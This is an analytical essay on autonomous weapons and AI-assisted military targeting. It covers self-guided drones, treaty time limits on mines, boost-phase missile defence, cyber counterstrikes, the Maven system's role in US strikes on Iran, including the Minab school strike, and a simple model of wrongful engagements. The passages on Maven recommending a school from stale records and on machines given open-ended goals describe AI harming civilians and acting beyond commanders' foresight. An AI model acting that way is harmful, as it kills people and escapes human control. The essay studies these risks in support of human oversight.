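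Some Russian drones already act alone for longer. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that in October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a strike drone that identifies and selects its own targets. On 6 July 2026 a drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in what a New York Times analysis called the first recorded Russian use of a fully autonomous attack drone (cited in *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera). Ukrainian officials found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage where they would have expected an antenna. The drone's makers had programmed it to spot a type of target, probably propane tanks. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that had autonomous guidance, and adds that some Russian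 designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

Nobody can renew or withdraw a drone's authority during flight if it has no antenna, so that authority lasts for the whole flight. Jamming gives Russia a reason to build such drones, but it does not explain why the drone should pick the target. Propane tanks don't move, so a person could have chosen particular ones before launch. The drone does not need a satellite signal to reach them either. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that these drones can now navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. The case for letting the drone choose in flight is stronger when the target moves, because a position fixed before launch may be useless by the time the drone arrives.

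An army can also protect the link between operator and drone instead of doing without it. Arab News' *The age of robotic warfare has arrived* describes drones that can strike up to 30 km from the front line while trailing an optical cable, which an enemy cannot jam. The operator stays in control until impact, so the drone does not need authority that lasts longer, although the cable limits where it can go.

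Both armies also use "sleeping drones", which Arab News says wait on the ground for hours until a target appears. If an operator watches through the camera and orders each attack, the wait adds to the drone's endurance but not to the persistence of its authority. If the drone attacks whatever fits its target profile, it is in effect a mine.

### Time limits on mines

For more than a century, treaties have limited how long some mines may stay dangerous. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids states to lay unanchored automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, unless the mines are built to go dead within an hour of the layer losing control of them. The hour works like the margin in a renewable grant because it starts only when the layer loses control, so a minelayer that stays in control can keep the mine active.

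Anchored contact mines have no such time limit, but they must become harmless as soon as they break loose. The drafters evidently worried less about mines that stayed where they were laid. The US Naval War College article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* points out that the convention effectively excludes modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without touching it. These would include the CAPTOR torpedo mine, which detected submarines by sound. The article adds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, although it has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states consistently do.

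The rules for mines on land are more exact. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to be designed so that no more than 10 per cent fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that makes it inoperable, for example because its battery runs flat. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

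For a field of 10,000 mines, this allows up to 1,000 to remain unexploded after 30 days and up to ten to work after 120. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit, the back-up has to disable 99 per cent of the remaining mines. These are design standards, so they don't guarantee how a batch will perform after years in storage. Countries could declare that they would put off compliance for older mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect.

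Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same standards unless they are in a marked area that military personnel monitor and that is fenced or otherwise closed to civilians. Before leaving the area, the soldiers must clear the mines or hand the area over to another state's forces that accept the same duties. Certain mines that throw fragments in one direction may go without the marking and fencing for up to 72 hours if they are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers watch the area.

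The protocol therefore sets stricter time limits where nobody is watching the mines than where somebody is. The limits do not depend on the speed of the mine or of the enemy. A mine that lasts 30 days explodes as quickly when triggered as one that lasts 30 years. The ICRC has proposed limits on duration for autonomous weapons more generally.

The protocol has large exceptions. It requires a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism on scattered anti-vehicle mines only "to the extent feasible", and gives no number of days for them. It does not cover anti-ship mines.

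The time limits also have a military disadvantage, since an enemy who knows about them can wait for most of the mines to destroy themselves. A commander who still needs the barrier after 30 days has to lay more mines, or fence the area and post soldiers to watch it. In either case, someone has to decide again that the mines should be there.

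## Does a fast adversary require broader targets, areas or goals?

A mine that destroys itself after 30 days can still kill the wrong person on the first day, because its time limit does not narrow its scope. An enemy's speed might force a defender to widen one part of a weapon's scope, such as the types of target, but not the area, the kinds of action or the goal.

### Types of target

An incoming missile is easy to describe to a machine, because it is small and fast and keeps getting closer to the ship.

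A missile's legal status is simple too. Under the laws of war, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The ICRC explains that weapons, military radars, tanks, fighter jets and warships generally qualify by nature. A hill can qualify only by its location, a hotel by its use while troops are staying there, and a bridge by its purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it.

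Whoever activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, without knowing which object will set it off. A tank will still be a military target three hours later, but a lorry requisitioned by an army may be back with its owner. The ICRC thinks that a weapon triggered by the sound and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship. But a weapon sent against utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. This would be a new rule, though it matches most present practice.

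Speed makes such a limit easier to keep. Airliners cruise at about 250 metres a second, so a gun that fires only at low objects approaching at more than 400 metres a second would not fire at them. It would also fire at many fast missiles of types nobody had seen before. The main danger would be to friendly fighters and missiles.

Slow weapons are harder to specify in a target profile. A Harpy drone flies at up to 51 metres a second, about the speed of a light aircraft. If the captain lowers the gun's minimum target speed far enough to include such drones, the profile may also fit light aircraft and helicopters. The captain has to broaden the profile because the enemy's weapons vary, but the slow ones leave more time to check each target. A drone at that speed takes about eight minutes to cover 25 km, so an officer can examine it before anyone shoots. The US Navy similarly kept a human in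 the loop for Phalanx's shots at small boats and helicopters.

A ship's radar may not detect a small drone until it is very close. If the ship first detects the drone at 2 km, it will arrive in about 40 seconds, and the crew needs some of that time to track it and fire. Against a swarm of such drones, the captain may have to let the gun fire automatically at anything that looks like one. This is a reason to broaden the target profile, but it comes from the drones' size and numbers rather than their speed. Better sensors would give the captain more time, and an order keeping civilian aircraft away would make the gun less likely to fire at one by mistake.

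Decoys don't call for a broader profile, because a decoy works by matching the existing one. Broadening the profile would make the gun fire at more decoys. The enemy could also make real weapons resemble harmless objects. The defender might then have to choose between firing at things that look harmless and letting some weapons through. The enemy creates this hard choice by deception and could do so with slow weapons too.

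### Hitting a missile just after launch

The strongest case for widening the permitted area to counter a fast adversary is boost-phase defence, which means hitting an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) while its engines are still burning. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by the American Physical Society, gives the timing for missiles launched from North Korea.

An ICBM would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston from 11,000 km away. Its engines burn for three to five minutes in the boost phase. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes in the midcourse phase, and its final fall through the atmosphere takes less than a minute. An ICBM is far faster than an ordinary anti-ship missile, but it gives the defender much more time because it comes from much farther away. The defender has very little time only when trying to hit the missile in its first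 few minutes of flight.

There are good reasons to try to intercept a missile early in its flight. One hit can keep all of its warheads from reaching their targets, and the missile has not yet released any decoys. According to the conference abstract *The "Golden Dome"*, space-based interceptors attract interest because midcourse defences face serious countermeasures and because interceptors on land, at sea or in the air cannot reach the missile in time from safe positions.

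The defence would not know where to aim an interceptor at the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 until about 65 seconds after launch, and would have to hit the missile by about 260 seconds to protect the whole continental United States. That leaves about 195 seconds for any human decision and the interceptor's flight. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns out sooner, and its figures are about 45 and 145 seconds, which leaves about 100 seconds.

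The longer a decision takes, the less distance an interceptor can cover. According to the American Physical Society, taking 30 seconds to decide would cut the reach of an interceptor with a top speed of 5 km a second by about 120 km against the Hwasong-15 and 135 km against the Hwasong-18. The interceptor would have to be launched closer to North Korea, whose defences may make the sea unsafe within 100 or 200 km of its coast. If a Hwasong-18 were launched at Boston from a site near the Chinese border, no interceptor in a safe position could catch it, even one launched at the first possible moment.

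#### Interceptors in orbit

Satellites can pass directly over North Korea, but they don't stay there, so a defence needs a great many of them to have a few in range at any moment. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate the number from how far each interceptor can reach:

reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − release time)

The release time is the delay between the missile's launch and the interceptor's. Against a hypothetical ICBM that burns for only 100 seconds, an interceptor flying at 4 km a second can reach 280 km if the release time is 30 seconds, or 220 km if it is 45. The area each interceptor covers is proportional to the square of its reach, so the extra 15 seconds raise the number of interceptors needed by about 60 per cent.

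The American Physical Society has made estimates for North Korea's existing missiles, with and without time for a human to decide. The society assumed that the missiles in each attack would take off almost together, and that the defence would not try to protect Alaska or the northern parts of the other states.

| Attack | Interceptors needed with no decision time | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
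|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Half a minute would let a person check whether the launch was an ICBM, some other missile or a trick. Allowing that time raises the number of orbital interceptors needed by 25 to 38 per cent against the Hwasong-15 and more than doubles it against the Hwasong-18. Leaving out the human decision in orbit is therefore mainly a way to save money. The American Physical Society puts the initial cost of 5,500 interceptors at $100 billion to $180 billion. At the same cost per interceptor, the extra 1,500 needed to allow a human decision against ten Hwasong-15s would cost roughly $27 billion to $49 billion, though cheaper launches could reduce these figures a great deal.

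#### The American programme

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, that would include space-based interceptors. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a broadly similar system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that about 60 per cent of this would pay for 7,800 satellites able to engage ten ICBMs launched almost simultaneously.

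Stein and colleagues infer from their own model that the budget office assumed a release time of about 15 seconds. They point out that this would leave no real time to decide, and that the system might fire at a peaceful space launch or a research rocket.

The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that twelve contractors had passed the interceptor programme's first ground tests by August 2026 and that flight tests will begin in 2027. The Pentagon aims to have a first working version of Golden Dome by the summer of 2028 and to finish it in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). But the finished system may not include boost-phase interceptors in space. Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome czar signals space-based interceptors not guaranteed, as DoD weighs cost* (2026)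 reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the military would not produce them if they proved unaffordable, "because we have other options to get after it". His remark suggests he thinks the United States has a choice in how it responds to enemy missiles.

The other options may not work. The American Physical Society concludes that no missile defence has yet been shown to be effective against a realistic ICBM attack. If a government decided that it must be able to stop ICBMs and that only a boost-phase defence could do so, the missiles' short burn time would force it to permit almost immediate shots, thousands of kilometres from home. However, Stein and colleagues argue that Russia and China could easily defeat such a defence too. Distance and decoys lead a defender to consider boost-phase interception, and speed affects what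 it must permit only after it has chosen that method.

#### Where the interceptors may fire

A boost-phase defence needs permission to act over other countries. Interceptors based at sea or in the air would usually meet a North Korean missile over China. A hit could also stop the engines but leave intact the warhead, which might then fall on China, Russia, Canada or part of the United States.

The permitted area can still be smaller than the area the satellites can cover. For example, a commander could allow shots only at missiles launched from North Korea. China would have to take this limit on trust, because the same satellites could also hit Chinese missiles.

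### Striking the gun that fired

An army under artillery fire can try to shoot down each shell or shoot back at the gun. The same radar can help with both, since it can project a shell's path forward to where it will land and backward to where it came from.

Suppose a shell takes 40 seconds to arrive. The defender has very little time to intercept it, and destroying the gun won't stop it. Return fire can prevent only the shells that the gun has not yet fired. The deadline for return fire depends on the gun's crew, who will drive away as soon as they can. If they leave three minutes after their first shot, the radar needs 20 seconds to locate them and the return shell flies for a minute, a human has 100 seconds to decide. (These figures are illustrative.)

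If the defender took the full 100 seconds, a gun firing four shells a minute would fire about six more, perhaps at soldiers who cannot intercept them. If the crew left after 80 seconds, there would be no time for a human decision, and only automatic return fire could hit the gun before it moved. Speed does matter here, but it favours an attack on an enemy who is getting away. The defender may get another chance to hit the gun if a drone follows it to its next position.

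The gun and the shell are both military objectives by nature. The main legal difference is their surroundings. A shell in flight is usually well away from civilians, although Lundgren and Wood note that falling debris can kill people. The gun may be next to a block of flats. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The ICRC points out that this harm depends on where and when the strike happens, which the user of an autonomous weapon may not know when activating it. The law also counts a defensive act of violence as an attack, so a commander cannot relax the test by calling the return fire defensive.

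The ICRC recommends strict limits on autonomous weapons, such as using them only where there are no civilians and restricting the number of strikes. A commander who knew that a valley had no civilians in it could permit automatic return fire into it and still require a human decision before anyone fired into the neighboring town.

### Blocking an intruder and striking back

Computer defenders face a similar choice. They can have their own system automatically disconnect a machine when it detects malicious software there. There is good reason to do so, because such software can spread through a network before anyone has read the alert. A false alarm could be serious if the machine runs hospital equipment, but the defenders own the machine and can reconnect it.

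Striking back means attacking somebody else's computer. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) define an autonomous cyber weapon as one that chooses its own actions as well as its targets. Those actions can include breaking into a network, staying there, stealing data, and disrupting or destroying systems. A defender can disconnect an infected machine without doing any of these things to anyone else.

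A fast intrusion does not usually require a counterstrike, because disconnecting the compromised machine is at least as quick and cuts off the intruder. A flood of traffic from outside is harder to stop, because blocking it at the edge of the network does little good once it has filled the connection. But the company that provides the connection can often filter the traffic before it arrives, which reduces the need for a counterstrike to disable the computers sending it.

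Attackers often work through computers they have hijacked, so a counterstrike may hit a clinic or a small business in a third country. Such a computer is not military by nature, and its part in the attack may end within minutes. An automatic counterstrike that copied itself from machine to machine could also spread out of control, as NotPetya did. That state-backed attack in 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries.

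Nayak and colleagues propose a score for human control, from 0 to 1. It combines how well the people responsible understand a system, can predict its actions, can override it, have time to intervene and can audit it afterwards. The minimum acceptable score rises with *p*, the probability that the most civilian-like target is in fact civilian:

minimum score = 0.7*p* + 0.28

If the target is 85 per cent likely to be civilian, the system needs a score of 0.875. If the target is certainly civilian, the system needs 0.98. The study's hypothetical well-governed system scores 0.91, so it passes only if that probability is 90 per cent or lower. The researchers chose the weights and thresholds for illustration, so the exact numbers mean little. But it makes sense to require more human control when there is more doubt about the target, and a defender who strikes back within seconds has had little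 time to reduce that doubt.

Some serious intrusions are also slow. In the Volt Typhoon operation, state-backed hackers had access to critical American infrastructure for at least five years. A government that discovers such an intrusion has to remove it quickly, but can take days to decide whether to retaliate. The main hope for an automatic counterstrike is that it will disable or deter the attacker, so the usual reason to permit one is to gain an advantage.

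### Bounded and open-ended goals

"Stop objects entering this sector" is a bounded goal. An officer can check whether the gun fired only at objects entering the sector, and the gun has nothing to shoot at when the sector is empty. "Defeat the attack" could also justify sinking the ships that launched the missiles, jamming the satellites that guide them, or destroying other launchers before they fire. It has no clear end, because the enemy may always be preparing another wave.

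In a 2017 document quoted by Lundgren and Wood, Britain's Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It added that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood object that such a strict definition lets a government deny having weapons that most others would call autonomous. Still, the ministry was right that giving a machine a goal is a large step beyond giving it a target.

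People who favour open-ended goals can argue that an enemy will learn any fixed instruction and exploit it. Stein and colleagues describe how this might happen to interceptors in orbit. China could regularly launch research rockets whose exhaust looked like an ICBM's, and a system instructed to hit every such launch would use up its interceptors. An enemy could also fire missiles from silos first, wait for the interceptors overhead to respond, then fire mobile missiles through the gap those interceptors left. A machine told to defeat the attack might hold some interceptors back.

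Human officers can also adapt by revising instructions between engagements. If suspicious research rockets keep appearing, they have days or weeks to change what the system may shoot at. If missiles that used to come from the north start coming from the east, a captain can order the gun to cover the east too. The ICRC also gives a legal reason for humans to stay involved. It considers instructions issued before an attack an insufficient precaution on their own, because commanders must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

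Revision is much harder within a single raid. An enemy might use software to change its weapons' direction and tactics every few seconds, while jamming cuts the defending machine off from its officers. The officers can prepare for some of this, for example by giving the gun advance permission to turn east if anything fast approaches from there. They can also let the machine choose which interceptors to fire, in what order and how many to keep in reserve, without letting it choose new types of target or new places to attack. These permissions cover much of the adaptation a defence needs during a raid, but a bounded system may still fail against a tactic that nobody foresaw.

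A machine free to invent its own response might succeed in that case, but its commander could not know beforehand what it would attack. The ICRC makes a similar objection to weapons that keep learning after an attack has begun. It thinks they would probably be indiscriminate by nature, because a commander could not reasonably anticipate their effects.

The pressure for an open-ended goal therefore comes mostly from the variety of an enemy's tactics and the hope of stopping an attack at its source. Speed adds to this pressure when the enemy changes tactics faster than officers can change the orders, but even then the machine first needs more freedom in how it defends the same sector.

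## Is the pace of AI-assisted offensive targeting forced or chosen?

A country that starts an air campaign picks the day and largely decides how much to attack at once, whereas a ship's captain can't decide when an enemy's missiles will arrive. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI could turn work that once took hours or days into seconds. He added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, RTÉ reported. Formally, then, no machine had authority to attack on its own, and only the tempo of the campaign had risen.

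### From sensor data to an approved strike

Much of the speed came from the Maven Smart System, software that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Maven collects satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target, and human analysts are responsible for checking the labels. When a user selects a target, the software ranks the available aircraft and weapons by criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Staff previously had to move the information between eight or nine systems.

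Maven also includes a large language model, which was Anthropic's Claude at the time of the first strikes. Commanders can ask for a list of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Maven only advises a human, so it is not an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition.

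Targeting can become faster without becoming less careful. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Maven project, said that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. Suppose one target took 100 minutes, split in that way, and software cuts the gathering from 97 minutes to 7. The same staff can now prepare ten times as many targets and still analyse each for 3 minutes, or prepare five times as many and analyse each for 13 minutes. Commanders decide whether to use the time saved to prepare more targets or to check each one more closely.

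CSIS says that 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what had been possible before Maven, and that the system can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. Its most striking evidence comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. But CSIS gives no figures for how often either group picked the wrong target.

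### How long could an approver spend on each target?

The average time for a review depends on the number of people and targets:

time per target = approvers working at once × time available ÷ number of targets

One person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, and twenty people dividing the work would have about 29 minutes. The pace later fell to between 300 and 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures that Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

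| Targets in 24 hours | One approver | Twenty approvers in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 500 | Nearly 3 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 300 | Nearly 5 minutes | 96 minutes |

Keeping 20 people at work around the clock in 12-hour shifts requires a staff of 40. With a staff of only 20, the time for each of the 1,000 targets falls to about 14 minutes.

The United States has not published how many people approved the strikes on Iran or how long they took. The cell of 20 worked in an exercise, and the real campaign may have been staffed differently. Officers may also have approved many targets before the war began. If 20 people had worked eight hours a day for ten days beforehand, they could have spent more than an hour and a half on each of the 1,000 targets. The figure of 86 seconds therefore only illustrates the pace, and nobody has shown that any officer worked that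 fast.

The best available evidence about actual review times is indirect. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), written for a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg report that drew on interviews with officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. According to this summary, staff had much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts, and Maven helped them build and vet target lists in minutes, which used to take hours. Some of those hours presumably went on gathering data, so the time for judgement may have shrunk by less than the total time did.

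Minutes may be enough to check some targets. Volunteers in the radar experiment by Kaza and colleagues checked each moving object in seconds. But an approver who wants to know what a building is used for today may have to compare several years of images and search more than one database.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though counts differ. A UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

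The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound, and the main American database still listed the site as military. According to Bloomberg, walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, likewise describes an uncorrected record, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

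Officials have given different weight to these causes. In March, some told the New York Times that new technology was probably not to blame and that the strike was a human error. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was one of the causes. The two accounts are compatible, since people can fail to correct a record and then rely too much on software that uses it.

Palantir told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that software could have performed such a check before the strike, though adding the safeguard afterward is not an admission of fault.

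Members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. Headlines such as International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) therefore go further than the public evidence, which consists mostly of anonymous officials' accounts of the inquiry.

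It is also unclear how much a slower pace would have helped. Extra time prevents this kind of mistake only if someone uses it to check a source that the original entry did not depend on. An approver who reread the same database for an hour would have found the same wrong entry, but a few minutes with a recent satellite image would probably have been enough to see a playground.

The Pentagon had staff whose job included such checks, but it dismissed or moved most of them before the war. According to Bloomberg, Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. If the one remaining official had reviewed all 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours without sleeping, they would have had 86 seconds for each, as shown in the table. Ten people sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes for each target. The cuts followed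 orders from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and had nothing to do with Iran's speed.

### Mobile launchers and fixed buildings

Supporters of a fast campaign can point to targets that soon move, such as a mobile missile launcher, which may stop, fire and drive away. Suppose a launcher stays in one place for 20 minutes, a drone takes 2 minutes to find it and a missile takes 8 minutes to reach it. That leaves 10 minutes to approve the strike, and a slower procedure would let the launcher escape and perhaps fire again.

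This deadline limits the reaction time for each launcher but doesn't require many strikes per day. If six launchers appeared at once, two approvers could spend 3 minutes on each and finish within the 10 minutes. Adding 900 factories and headquarters to the day's list wouldn't give anyone more time for the launchers, and might take approvers away from them.

A fixed building does not impose such a deadline just because it is a military target. Klare reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 for command and control, 1,500 for air defence and 1,450 that belonged to Iran's industrial base. These categories don't separate mobile targets from fixed ones. Air-defence launchers are often mobile, but factories are not, and the industrial targets alone were about 11 per cent of the total.

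A better argument for hitting many fixed sites quickly is that the defender reacts once the first bombs fall. Commanders leave their headquarters, crews move equipment out of depots, and surviving air defences start shooting. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the first 24 hours of strikes, and might well have been somewhere else if the attackers had waited another day. American officials also say that rapid, repeated strikes kept Iran from rebuilding its forces. An attacker who spread the same 1,000 strikes over a fortnight would lose much of this advantage.

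But officers can approve targets at different times even if the bombs must land together. The United States chose the date of the attack, so its officers could have examined the fixed sites over weeks and used the last hours to check for changes. That final check would still be necessary, because a file that was correct in January may be wrong by the end of February. The error at Minab, however, was at least eight years old, so an early review would have had the same chance of catching it as a late one.

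If officers could not check the whole list in time, the government could have started with a shorter one or waited. Waiting might have lost it the advantage of surprise or let Iran disperse its forces. Either setback could be serious, and an outsider cannot measure how serious. But a government can weigh such setbacks against the risk of hitting a school, whereas the crew of a ship under attack by a very fast missile has no slower option that would save the ship.

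Speed was also a stated policy before the war. The Lowy Institute recounts that Hegseth promoted an "AI-first" strategy for the armed forces in January 2026 and, in a speech a few days later, urged them to "accelerate like hell". In March, Cooper said AI helped leaders to make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react". Being faster than an enemy is an advantage worth having, but wanting that advantage does not mean there is no alternative.

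By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets had been "mostly exhausted", but the war continued. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The outcome makes it harder to argue that every fixed target had to be hit as soon as possible. It does not prove that a slower campaign would have gone better, since Iran might have used the time to repair its air defences.

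Launchers and some other fleeting targets therefore do require a quick response. The United States chose the pace for factories, depots and old compounds, sometimes for good military reasons.

### Does quick approval let the machine choose?

Formally, an officer who approves every strike decides the scope of the attack, but critics argue that a hurried officer leaves that decision to the machine. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

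Whether they are right depends on how many bad suggestions the officers reject. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong. If the officers reject 18 of those 20, the force attacks two wrong targets, but if they reject only two, it attacks 18. If they approve everything, the software's list determines what the force attacks.

The usual explanation for a failure to catch errors is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, fears this bias could turn approval into "a mere formality". This is an expert's concern about Iran, not a measurement. Kahn and colleagues found that the West Point cadets they studied over-relied on an algorithm's advice less than members of the public did, which suggests that military training may help.

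The cadets, however, formed their own view before they saw any advice. A Maven user who clicks on a yellow box sees the machine's suggestion first, and may find it harder to judge independently. An officer in an air campaign may also have hundreds more files waiting. For both reasons, automation bias could be worse in a real campaign than the study suggests, though we can't work out from its results how much worse.

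People also approve the wrong target without AI. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position. Ramos gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting it make the decision. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that only copies existing procedures can speed up the same errors.

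It is unclear from Maven's early use whether it makes targeting safer. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, studied American strikes in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased when AI came into use, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

The Minab strike partly supports the critics. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected the software to flag stale intelligence, but Palantir says that finding such flaws was not its responsibility. If both accounts are right, those staff were relying on a check that neither they nor the software carried out. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, but that person may have added little to it.

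Even so, humans still set part of the campaign's scope. They chose the country, the aims of the war and the kinds of target to look for, and they had created the old record that listed the school as a military site. When people approve targets in a hurry, they can hand the machine the choice of individual objects within those limits, and some of that choice may pass to whoever last updated the database.

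An armed force could measure how much its approvers contribute by adding known schools and clinics to the target list in an exercise and counting how many they reject. The approvers would need the same number of files and the same time for each as in a real campaign, because a high score with half an hour per target would be poor evidence of how well people do with 86 seconds.

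## How does widening one dimension change the risk from the others?

A commander can set tempo, persistence and scope separately, but their effects on risk combine. An exercise with mock schools and clinics planted among the targets would show how often approvers let a wrong target through. The number of wrong targets a force hits in a day also depends on how many harmless objects its weapons come across. A weapon authorized to search a large area for a long time comes across far more of them, so the same error rate leads to more wrong strikes.

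### How area and time multiply

Suppose that harmless objects, such as fishing boats and friendly aircraft, turn up at a steady rate, and that a weapon has the same small chance of wrongly engaging each one. For a single grant of authority:

expected wrongful engagements = arrivals per square km per hour × area × hours × chance of wrongly engaging each

The model and its numbers are illustrative. Harmless objects arrive at a rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour, and the weapon has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly engaging each one. If it is authorised to operate over 10 square kilometres for half an hour, the expected number of wrongful engagements is 0.001, or one per thousand such grants of authority. Over 1,000 square kilometres and 24 hours, the weapon meets 480 harmless objects on average and wrongly engages 4.8 of them.

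| Area | Half an hour | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 square km | 0.001 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 square km | 0.1 | 4.8 |

Extending the time alone adds about 0.05 to the expected number, and enlarging the area alone adds about 0.1, but doing both adds 4.8. A ministry that extends the time one year and enlarges the area the next could therefore badly misjudge the second change if it relied on a study of the original half-hour grant.

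Adding types of target usually raises the chance of error. A gun allowed to fire at small boats as well as missiles, for example, can mistake a fishing boat for a target. If the chance of error rose from 1 to 3 per cent, the number of wrongful engagements would rise from 0.001 to 0.003 for the smallest grant in the table and from 4.8 to 14.4 for the largest.

A higher tempo can have the same effect. Suppose a short hold before each shot would let an officer catch four errors out of five, cutting the chance of error from 1 per cent to 0.2. Firing without the hold then adds 0.0008 wrongful engagements under the smallest grant and 3.84 under the largest. This supports the advice of Boulanin and colleagues to tighten other limits when a weapon must act at machine speed. In the model, a captain who gives up the hold can cancel the added risk by cutting the duration to a fifth.

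Renewals reduce the expected number of wrongful engagements only if the officer sometimes withholds authority, for instance by switching the gun off when a ferry is due or after the first mistake. If the officer renews every time, 48 half-hour grants with an expected 0.001 wrongful engagements each add up to 0.048, the same as one 24-hour grant over the same area.

### How much can a faulty weapon do before someone stops it?

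Some faults make a weapon misjudge one object after another. Tempo then affects the damage directly:

engagements before a human can stop the fault = rate of engagements × stopping time

If a human needs 60 seconds to stop the weapon, it carries out twelve engagements in that time when firing once every five seconds, but only one when firing once a minute. If nobody can stop it, the maximum number of engagements is the rate multiplied by the time left in the grant. The captain's original grant, with four engagements a minute for 20 minutes, allowed at most 80. The 12-hour version allowed up to 2,880, if the targets and ammunition lasted.

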